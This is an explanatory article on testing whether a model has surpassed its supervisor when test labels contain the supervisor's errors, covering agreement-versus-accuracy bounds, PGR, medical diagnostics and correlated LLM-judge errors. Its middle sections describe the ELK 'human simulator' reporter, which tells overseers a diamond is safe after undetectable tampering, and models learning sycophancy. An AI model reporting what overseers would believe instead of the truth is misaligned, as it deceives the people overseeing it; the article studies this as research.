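# Testing whether a model has surpassed its supervisor when the test labels contain the supervisor's errors

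## How can a correct model be marked wrong?

Developers usually train a model on problems with answers attached, then test it on problems whose answers they have kept back. The supervisor is the person, group or other model that supplies the training answers, and it often supplies the test answers too. This causes little trouble when the supervisor knows the subject well, since a few mistakes in the answer key barely affect scores. But it becomes a problem when the model may have surpassed the supervisor, because the model is marked wrong each time it correctly answers a question the supervisor got wrong.

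Human supervisors are already in this position on specialist questions. PhD holders and PhD students can err as much as 40% of the time on some narrow kinds of physics problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites this figure to explain why good training labels become scarce as problems get harder.

### Easy problems, hard problems and three kinds of label

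"Easy" and "hard" describe how well the supervisor can label a problem, which may have little to do with how difficult it is for the model. Hase and colleagues define the terms by people's ability to label correctly, and they list several things that can make a problem hard. It may require a specialist or take a long time to solve, or people who solve it may remain unsure of their solution. Experts of similar standing may disagree while accepting that an objective answer exists. A reliable method may exist but be expensive, as a scientific experiment is. Since nobody can measure all this directly, researchers use stand-ins such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the five difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. They gave their models worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only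 the questions for levels 4 and 5. Easy-to-hard generalization is a model's performance on hard problems after training only on easy, reliably labeled ones.

The true rule is the mapping from problems to correct answers. It exists even if nobody knows it, just as a large number is either prime or not before anyone checks. A supervisor label is the answer the supervisor gives, right or wrong. A gold label comes from a source more reliable than the supervisor, such as a proof checker, the result of a game or an event that has since taken place. A held-out expert label comes from a person more skilled than the supervisor, and developers use it only for testing. Experts also make mistakes, so their labels can be much better than the supervisor's but still less reliable than gold labels.

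A model's agreement score is the share of test problems on which it gives the supervisor's answer, and its true accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows formally that treating imperfect human labels as the truth yields an estimate of something other than true accuracy.

The substitution happens for practical reasons. In one benchmark that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes, senior engineers scored 15 of 54 directories for quality. The researchers then tuned a strong language model until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and had it label the other 39, because the alternative was to have no benchmark. They acknowledge that for most of the benchmark they measure agreement with a model's labels.

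### A test of 1,000 hard problems

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 hard test problems and gets 800 right. A model that answers all 1,000 correctly matches the supervisor on only those 800, so its agreement score is 80%. A model that copies every one of the supervisor's answers, including the 200 wrong ones, scores 100%.

Real models fall somewhere between. Of the 800 problems the supervisor solved, two models might each get 760 right and 40 wrong. On the 200 problems the supervisor got wrong, Model A answers 150 correctly and repeats the supervisor's error on 50, while Model B answers 10 correctly and repeats the error on 190. A correction is a problem that the model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong, and a shared error is a problem on which both give the same wrong answer.

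| | Right where the supervisor is right (of 800) | Corrections (of 200) | Shared errors (of 200) | Agreement score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Perfect copier | 800 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Model A | 760 | 150 | 50 | 81% | 91% |
| Model B | 760 | 10 | 190 | 95% | 77% |

Model A's agreement score is (760 + 50) / 1,000, or 81%, and its true accuracy is (760 + 150) / 1,000, or 91%. For Model B, the same calculations give 95% and 77%. A is therefore 14 points more accurate than B but scores 14 points lower on the test. This happens because A corrects 140 more of the supervisor's errors than B does, and the test marks each correction wrong and each repeated error right. Of the 190 answers that the test marks wrong for Model A, 150 are correct.

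The supervisor's true accuracy is 80%. Only Model A shows beyond-supervisor performance, meaning a true accuracy higher than the supervisor's. A developer who chose between the two models by test score would deploy Model B, which is less accurate than the supervisor.

Medical laboratories had a similar problem with DNA-amplification tests for infections. The new tests seemed to produce false positives when compared with cell culture, the older reference method, but many of these were real infections that the culture had missed.

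### Why training on easy problems leaves the question open

A bad test matters more because training on easy problems cannot guarantee that a model learns the true rule. Suppose a supervisor multiplies small numbers flawlessly but regularly drops a carry in long products. One model learns to multiply, and another learns to answer as the supervisor would, including the dropped carries. Both models give the same answers on small products, so they have the same training error, and adding more small products would not distinguish them. Long products would, but if the supervisor labels those too, the model that drops carries gets the better score.

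*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) deliberately creates a related ambiguity. The researchers trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, the Bob rule accepts a sum exactly when its first digit is one too high. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice prompts alone. They point out that this training fits two explanations equally well, since the probe may be detecting either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. Only the Bob prompts can distinguish the two, because there the model's output differs from the correct answer. The researchers could run this check because they had constructed both the true and the false labels.

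*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem in more detail through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome is good. Some plans are too intricate for them to follow, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can produce reassuring footage. But to predict that footage for the right reasons, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computation.

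The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label confidently, and hope that it still answers honestly on complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that both fit this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. In simple scenes, that person would believe what they should believe, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss,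 the error figure that training tries to reduce. But after a swap that no viewer could detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

A labeler's mistake breaks the tie in favour of the human simulator, which reproduces it. The authors observe that the simulator is in some sense the right account of the data, since human judgment produced the labels. If the same people also label the test scenes, including those with undetectable swaps, the simulator scores 100%, like the perfect copier above, and the translator loses a mark for every such swap it reports.

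Christiano and colleagues worried less about labeling errors than about the chance that training would find the simulator even with flawless labels. They saw several ways to reduce the errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a human is confident that another answer is better, have an AI critic point out possible human mistakes, or recheck the few examples with an outsized influence on the result. The researchers also expected that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should do no harm.

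That is a reasonable position about training data, because developers can restrict training to scenes that people understand. But a test on hard problems is meant to cover the cases where the supervisor is unreliable. If the testers throw out every doubtful case, only easy problems remain.

It is unclear how often training would produce a copier, and an earlier Alignment Forum post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives arguments on both sides. The hopeful argument is that a model that already uses some fact to do its job may need only a simple translation step to report that fact honestly. But predicting what a human would say is also natural to learn, especially for a system that already predicts people as part of its work, because it can reuse the same machinery.

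In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) think that strong pretrained models should already represent many tasks well, so flawed labels need only draw out an existing ability. They also warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, which would make it easier for them to copy their supervisors than it is for the models in current experiments.

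Whether a model learns its supervisor's errors also depends on the kind of error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. A model may not learn the supervisor's errors if reproducing them would require a more complex function. But a systematic error can be a simple pattern, and learning it reduces the model's loss on many examples at once. The paper's example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which models can learn when feedback rewards agreement. A model's agreement with the supervisor's labels can't show whether it has learned the errors, because copying the supervisor is the surest way to get a high score.

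### Testing where somebody knows the answer

To find out what a model has learned, researchers mostly use problems with known answers and arrange for the supervisor not to know them. Burns and colleagues train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, then score both against gold labels. This lets them detect weak-to-strong generalization, in which the strong model outperforms its supervisor. They concede in a footnote that for tasks beyond human evaluation "we will not have access to ground truth labels". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) make the same concession about their own test set in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers work this way because they would have nothing to measure progress against in a domain where human experts really do struggle.

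Such an experiment is a proxy test. It uses a setting where the truth is known to predict what will happen in one where it is not, so the prediction is only as good as the resemblance between the two. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) argues that humans would be poor proxies for ground truth in judging a superhuman model. It instead looks for logical contradictions among the model's own decisions, such as a chess engine giving opposing valuations to equivalent positions. A contradiction exposes a mistake even when nobody can say which answer is correct, but this method can miss mistakes because a model's answers can be consistent and still all be wrong.

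Burns and colleagues disclose that they also used gold labels before the final scoring, checking their results against them many times while refining their methods. To limit the effect, they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. If a team's only labels for the hard problems came from the supervisor, it would have to refine its methods against the agreement score, and every adjustment that moved a model from A's behavior toward B's would look like progress.

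## What does a score against flawed labels tell us?

Corrections lower a model's agreement score and shared errors raise it. If a model makes as many corrections as shared errors, its agreement score equals its true accuracy. Otherwise the score is off by the difference between the correction rate and the shared-error rate.

### Corrections and shared errors

A model agrees with its supervisor when both are right and when both give the same wrong answer. It is accurate when both are right and when it alone is right. The problems that both get right count towards both totals, so they drop out when we subtract one total from the other. That leaves:

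true accuracy = agreement score + rate of corrections − rate of shared errors

Each rate is a share of all the test problems. The equation holds for any number of possible answers, because a problem that the model and supervisor get wrong with different answers counts towards none of these rates. Model A made 150 corrections and 50 shared errors on 1,000 problems, so its accuracy is 81% + 15% − 5% = 91%. Model B's accuracy is 95% + 1% − 19% = 77%.

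We can do these sums only because the example includes the correct answers. A developer with just the supervisor's labels would see the 81% and the 95%, but couldn't tell which disagreements were corrections.

A longer test would only measure the 81% more precisely, leaving the other two terms as uncertain as before. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) likewise warns makers of medical tests that adding more subjects to a study does nothing to reduce bias.

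### The best and worst cases

Developers may know roughly how often the supervisor is wrong, for instance because a specialist has checked a sample of the labels. They can combine this error rate with the agreement score to put upper and lower bounds on the model's accuracy.

Take problems with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Let D be the share of problems on which the model and the supervisor disagree, e the supervisor's error rate, m the model's error rate and c the rate of corrections. With only two answers, whenever the model and the supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model corrects c of the supervisor's errors and repeats the other e − c. Of the disagreements, c are corrections and the other D − c are the model's own mistakes. Its total error rate is therefore:

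m = (e − c) + (D − c) = D + e − 2c

Only c is unknown. There can't be more corrections than disagreements, or more corrections than supervisor errors, so c is at most the smaller of D and e. Putting that value into the equation gives the lowest possible error rate, |D − e|. At the other extreme the model corrects nothing, and its error rate is D + e. If D + e is more than 1, however, the disagreements are too numerous to miss the supervisor's errors altogether. At least D + e − 1 of them must be corrections, which limits the model's error rate to 2 − D − e. So:

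|D − e| ≤ m ≤ min(D + e, 2 − D − e)

Statisticians call such bounds sharp because narrowing them would require more information. Each end corresponds to a possible arrangement of right and wrong answers that gives the same D and e.

Model A disagrees with the labels on 190 of 1,000 problems (D = 0.19), and its supervisor got 200 of them wrong (e = 0.20). In the best case, all 190 disagreements are corrections, so the model repeats only the remaining 10 errors and its accuracy is 99%. In the worst case, all 190 disagreements are on problems the supervisor got right, and the model also repeats all 200 of the supervisor's errors, so its accuracy is 61%. Model B disagrees on only 50 problems, so its accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

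| Agreement with a supervisor who is 80% accurate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% (Model B) | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 81% (Model A) | 61% | 99% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |

A model that had learned the true rule would disagree with this supervisor on 20% of the problems, so very high agreement is evidence against having learned it. Model B disagreed on only 50 problems, so it must have repeated at least 150 of the supervisor's 200 errors. If a model's score climbs from 80% to 95% during training, its highest possible accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, while its lowest possible accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. A high score therefore gives some assurance that the model is not very bad.

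A score against flawed labels can't show that the model is better than the supervisor. As long as the supervisor is right at least half the time, the lowest true accuracy the model could have, given its score, is never higher than the supervisor's. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a model that scores between 60% and 100% could be better or worse than the supervisor.

Some spam filters are in this position. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that email users make more errors when labeling messages than the best filters do, even when the filters learned from labels of the same kind. Suppose a filter is wrong on 1% of messages and the users who label the test are wrong on 3%. The same bounds, applied in reverse, put the filter's apparent error rate between 2% and 4%, and at least three-quarters of its apparent errors would be the users'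 mistakes.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the labels are 90% accurate and a classifier agrees with 90% of them. The classifier could be perfect, disagreeing only where the labels are wrong. It could also be 80% accurate, repeating every labeling error and making as many mistakes of its own on correctly labeled items. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how much the classifier's errors overlap with the labelers', not just how often the labelers are wrong.

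Resnick and colleagues think that few real evaluations face this problem in full, because it requires three conditions: a correct answer exists, nobody can supply it for the test, and a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. If the task is to judge whether a joke is funny, the classifier should match people's opinions, so scoring it against them is reasonable. But a test of whether a model has surpassed its supervisor on hard problems usually meets all three conditions. The true rule exists, the supervisor doesn't know it, and the test is about the borderline cases.

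When there are more than two possible answers, the model and the supervisor can both be wrong without agreeing, but the same bounds apply as long as the agreement score is at least e. A more serious problem is that developers may not know e. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) calculates the range for every plausible error rate and combines the results. If the supervisor's error rate is somewhere between 10% and 30%, Model A's accuracy could be anywhere from 51% to 100%, and Model B's from 65% to 95%.

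### Why comparing models doesn't solve the problem

A flawed answer key shifts every model's score by the same amount, and so preserves their ranking, if every model has the same surplus of corrections over shared errors. But Model A has a surplus of 10 points and Model B a deficit of 18, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) warn of the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect reference can bias every common measure of how two tests compare.

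Performance gap recovered (PGR), the usual measure in research on weak supervisors, is also a comparison, and it fails in a stranger way. It divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gain that the same student makes when it trains on gold labels:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (gold-trained student − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on gold labels. Burns and colleagues use gold labels to score the supervisor, the student, and the model trained on gold labels, so the problem described here does not affect their results.

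Suppose Model A is the student, and the gold-trained version is 95% accurate and agrees with the supervisor on 83% of the problems. Model A's true PGR is (91 − 80) / (95 − 80), or 0.73. If we score all three against the supervisor's labels instead, the supervisor gets 100%, so the numerator and denominator both become negative. The apparent PGR is (81 − 100) / (83 − 100), or 1.12, which suggests that weak supervision worked better than gold labels.

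The two minus signs cancel, leaving 19 / 17, which is the student's rate of disagreement with the supervisor divided by the gold-trained student's rate. Any disagreement raises the PGR, whether or not the student is right. A student that guessed at random on each two-answer problem would get the highest PGR in the table below.

| Student | True accuracy | Agreement score | True PGR | Apparent PGR |
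|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 81% | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Model B | 77% | 95% | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Perfect copier | 80% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −2.00 | 2.94 |

The original bias returns if developers know the supervisor's accuracy of 80% and enter it in the formula, but use agreement scores for the two students. Model A gets (81 − 80) / (83 − 80), or 0.33, while Model B gets (95 − 80) / (83 − 80), or 5. PGR also requires a student trained on gold labels, and developers who have enough of these labels to train one could set some aside for the test.

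### Correcting the score by assuming independent errors

Developers could calculate a single figure for accuracy instead of a range if they assumed something about how the model's errors overlap with the supervisor's. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent, meaning the model is just as likely to be wrong on a problem the supervisor got right as on one the supervisor got wrong.

Let a be the model's true accuracy, b the supervisor's accuracy and s the agreement score. On two-answer problems the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. Under independence, this happens with probability:

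s = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Solving for a gives:

a = (s + b − 1) / (2b − 1)

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied this relation because accurate labels are expensive. They asked how many cheap, error-prone labels are worth one perfect label in a test, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. Their assumption is reasonable when labelers make careless slips unrelated to the classifier. They also derived bounds for when the assumption fails.

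For Model A, the formula gives (0.81 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60, or about 1.02. For Model B, it gives 1.25. An accuracy above 100% is impossible, and we know that both scores and the supervisor's accuracy are right, so the assumption that the model's errors are independent of the supervisor's must be false. Under independence, even a perfect model would be expected to agree with the supervisor on only 80% of the problems. A higher score means that the model's errors coincide with the supervisor's more often than chance would explain. Model A is wrong on 5% of the problems that the supervisor solved and 25% of those that the supervisor missed. For Model B, the figures are 5% and 95%.

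In practice b would be an estimate, and a slight error in it could produce an excess as small as Model A's. Estimation error would be a much less plausible explanation for an excess as large as Model B's.

Cases in which the formula returns a believable number are more worrying. If a model agrees with the same supervisor on 78% of the problems, the corrected accuracy is 97%. But the bounds allow anything from 58% to 98%, and the 97% doesn't show whether independence holds. Resnick and colleagues consider the independence assumption generally unsafe for classifiers scored against human labels. It is even harder to defend when the model was trained on the supervisor's labels, because the model may have learned the supervisor's errors.

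*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) describes a comparison by Holodnak and colleagues of ways to estimate accuracy from several error-prone labelers. The methods that assumed independent errors became less reliable as the labelers' errors became more dependent.

Medical statisticians use a similar correction, which Staquet and colleagues published in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested it on simulated patients. It worked well when the errors were independent, except that it sometimes returned impossible values when the disease was very rare or very common. In one simulation, the average estimate for a quantity that cannot exceed 1 was more than 5 trillion. The correction failed when the errors were dependent, unless the dependence was very weak.

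The same researchers reanalyzed data on a cell-sample test for precancerous lesions in people with HIV. The test appeared to detect 65% of the lesions when they compared it with biopsy, and 89% after they corrected for biopsy's errors. Both numbers are possible, and a doctor who used the wrong one could misjudge whether to rely on the test.

### How this works out in medicine

Medical researchers judge a new test against an older one, which they call the reference. They usually report the new test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

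Blood culture, the standard reference test for typhoid, produces essentially no false positives but misses about half of all infections. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) used a hypothetical example to show how this affects the evaluation of a new test. They assumed that 20% of patients have typhoid and that the new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 would be infected, and culture would find 100 of them.

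If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test detects 80 of the 100 infections that culture found, so its apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. But it also detects 80 of the 100 infections that culture missed, and the comparison counts these as false alarms, along with 80 real false alarms among the healthy patients. The apparent specificity is therefore 82.2% instead of the true 90%.

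The result changes if the tests tend to miss the same patients. Storey and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results among infected patients. The new test still detects 160 of the 200 infections, but 96 of these are now among the 100 that culture found. A true sensitivity of 80% therefore appears as 96%. The apparent specificity is 84%, still too low, because the new test detects 64 infections that culture missed.

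They consider some overlap likely, since typhoid tests often look for related biological signs. Their review of real studies also found a combined sensitivity of 96% for DNA-amplification tests compared with blood culture. Those tests may be that sensitive, but a test with a true sensitivity of 80% could produce the same figure.

The direction of the bias in this example is fairly typical. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that a classifier commonly looks worse than it is when the reference's errors are independent of its own, and better than it is when the two sets of errors are strongly correlated. With weaker correlation, the bias can be in either direction. Foody simulated a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss and scored it against a reference that was 70% accurate and had correlated errors. The classifier did well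 on a measure that should be zero for a coin toss. The identity above shows how this can happen. If a classifier is right half the time and repeats all of the reference's errors, its agreement score is 50% + 30%, or 80%.

Two studies from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest how much a test's measured accuracy depends on whether it shares a source of error with the reference test. Both used a laboratory PCR test as the reference. PCR detects the virus's genetic material but misses some infections. One study evaluated BinaxNOW, a rapid test made by Abbott. In the final results of the study for its emergency authorization, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR had found. Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and calculated that BinaxNOW had missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

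Both tests used swabs, typically from the same place, so both were likely to miss an infection if there was no virus there. Any infected people whom BinaxNOW caught and PCR missed would have tested positive on BinaxNOW and negative on PCR. Too few people had those results to bring BinaxNOW's miss rate below 20%. Similarly, Model B disagreed with its supervisor too rarely to have corrected many errors, so its accuracy has a low upper limit.

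The other study evaluated chest CT scans, which don't depend on a swab. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) recount in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the scans had an apparent sensitivity of 97% and an apparent specificity of only 25%. The study's researchers acknowledged that the specificity might be too low, because a single PCR test can miss early infections. Some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been real cases. The researchers also thought the sensitivity might be too high.

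If the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard, the FDA tells manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. This makes reporting more honest, but it doesn't show how accurate the new test is. The FDA therefore recommends using a reference standard on at least some subjects if the manufacturer wants to report accuracy.

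Obradović shows how much an assumption about shared errors can narrow the range of possible accuracies. In one of his examples, the reference is 90% accurate and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time, so the new test's accuracy could be from 80% to 100%, as in the example from Resnick and colleagues. He then assumes that whenever the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. This lowers the top of the range to 90%, because the new test's accuracy can exceed its agreement score only if it avoids more of the reference's errors than it repeats.

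For Model B, this assumption would be correct but would leave the highest possible accuracy at 85%, because the model's score already implies that it repeated at least 150 of the supervisor's 200 errors. For Model A, the assumption would be wrong. It would lower the highest possible accuracy from 99% to 81%, but the model corrected three-quarters of the supervisor's errors and is 91% accurate. A developer could not tell from the two scores alone that the assumption was right for one model and wrong for the other. They would need evidence about how often models repeat their labelers' mistakes.

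## Do models repeat their labelers' mistakes?

On problems with two possible answers, an agreement score is too high if the model repeats more than half of its supervisor's errors, and too low if it repeats fewer. Model A repeated 50 of its supervisor's 200 errors and Model B repeated 190. Experiments with real models have found both patterns.

### Mislabeled images

Some of the best-known evidence that models copy errors comes from image recognition. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. For each test set, they had a model predict every example's label without having seen it. They used these predictions to estimate how often labelers mistook each category for every other, and flagged the examples where the predictions most clearly favored a different label.

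Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. The workers saw the original label and the model's suggestion, and said whether one, both or neither applied. If fewer than three workers supported the original label, the researchers counted it as an error. About half of the flagged examples had label errors by this standard.

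The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was about 6% for the ImageNet photographs that researchers commonly use as a test set. Experts later checked a sample of the ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

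For 1,428 of the ImageNet pictures, the workers agreed on a different label. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 models on these pictures against both the original and the corrected labels. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. In general, larger models matched the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often. The same reversal appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10, another image collection, although only 18 pictures there had an agreed correction.

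Rankings on the full benchmarks did not change, because too few of the pictures were mislabeled. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if pictures with a correctable label made up about 9% of the test instead of 3%.

The larger networks may have learned which mistakes labelers tend to make. People are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, so a network that can detect what makes a tiger look like a cheetah can also predict some of the mistakes. But Northcutt and colleagues left the cause open, and designers may instead have tuned the larger networks to the flawed test labels over the years, without the networks learning anything from errors in the training data.

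The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. A model that predicts a picture's original label can't also predict the corrected one, so some reversal is inevitable. The corrections for ImageNet also began as suggestions from ResNet-50. This could favor networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to 2nd.

### Students that repeat fewer errors as they grow

Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend when they trained large language models on the labels of smaller ones. Larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller students did, especially on problems the supervisor had got wrong, even though they were trained to imitate it and had more capacity to do so. The students still copied some errors. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, whereas a perfect model would agree only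 as often as the supervisor was right.

Copying also depended on how the students were trained and for how long. They often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. This could be reduced by adding a confidence loss, a training term that encourages the student to make confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. With this term, the student's agreement score fell below its true accuracy in a few cases, as Model A's does.

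In a later experiment with smaller, openly available models, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*) trained 12 pairs of students and supervisors on 15 two-answer tasks, using a confidence-based training method from the earlier work. On problems that the supervisor got wrong but the student could solve after training on gold labels, students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 72% correctly and repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28%. Scoring students by their agreement with the supervisor would therefore have understated their accuracy on these problems.

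### Errors that a student can predict

Model size alone can't explain both sets of results, since larger models repeated more errors in one and fewer in the other. Burns and colleagues suspected that the important factor was how easily a student could imitate the errors, and tested this by constructing different kinds of errors.

In one experiment, a language model turned each science question into a long list of numbers, or features. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features, and the student was the same kind of classifier with access to all of them. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra features. The student hardly improved on the supervisor, and its agreement score was well above the supervisor's accuracy.

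Next, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. No feature can predict a random flip, so the student had no pattern of errors to learn and became much more accurate than the labels.

They then combined the two kinds of error by training a supervisor on 300 features and adding random flips to its labels. A student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it had filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

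The researchers also fine-tuned language models on labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors quickly, presumably because length is easy to detect. In the most extreme test, the researchers gave every question an extra sentence stating the weak supervisor's answer. Students could repeat that answer, and they recovered almost none of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 without the extra sentence).

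Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the same effect mathematically for simple students that, like the classifiers above, combine features linearly. Let f be the true rule and e the supervisor's error, so that the labels are f + e. The error can be split into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other: p, which some combination of the student's features can express, and q, which none can. If the features can also express f, then a student with unlimited training data learns f + p. The mean squared errors are:

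supervisor: ‖p‖² + ‖q‖²

student: ‖p‖²

The student inherits all of p and none of q. Two supervisors can therefore be equally accurate and have very different effects on the same student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 if the larger part of the error lies outside what its features can express and 6 if it lies inside. (The student can do worse than its supervisors because in this example its features can't fully express the true rule.)

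Li and Cai also prove that no amount of data without correct answers is enough to determine which case applies. They construct two situations with identical problems, supervisors' labels and student's answers, where only the unseen true rule differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student more accurate than that supervisor in one situation and less accurate in the other. Their proofs do not cover fine-tuned language models, which are not linear, but the experiments above suggest that they behave similarly.

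The image and language results probably conflict because their labelers make different kinds of errors. When people confuse similar-looking animals, their errors follow visual details that a large network can detect better than a small one. A small language model's errors come partly from its limited ability, and a larger model may have no feature that predicts what the smaller one would miss. Extra capacity helps a student learn the true rule, but also any errors that its features can predict.

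### When a model supplies the test labels

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. The two may make the same mistakes even if neither has trained on the other's labels, because they learned from similar data. Their rate of agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes, since two very accurate models will agree on most problems whether or not their errors are related.

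An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this. It starts with the share of problems on which both models are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent. It then divides the result by the largest value it could have taken:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Model A and its supervisor are both right or both wrong on 81% of the problems. Model A is 91% accurate and its supervisor is 80% accurate, so if their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.20 = 74.6% of the problems. The error consistency is therefore (0.81 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) = 0.25. Model B's error consistency is 0.85.

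Goel and colleagues modified this measure in two ways to make CAPA ("chance adjusted probabilistic agreement"). First, CAPA treats two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as a match. Second, it uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, which is how often they would agree if each picked its answer at random according to its probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these values over all questions.

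To find the expected agreement, Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that give the correct option the same average probabilities as the real ones, p₁ and p₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With n options per question:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

The final step uses the same formula as error consistency. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more. Since p₁ and p₂ depend on the correct answers, a developer who has only the supervisor's labels can't calculate CAPA.

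Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another developer. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. In the training experiments, students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors.

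They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes overlapped more among the more capable ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

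Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Less accurate models scored too high because the errors they shared with that model counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was mistaken. A model that has surpassed its grader would therefore tend to receive too low a score.

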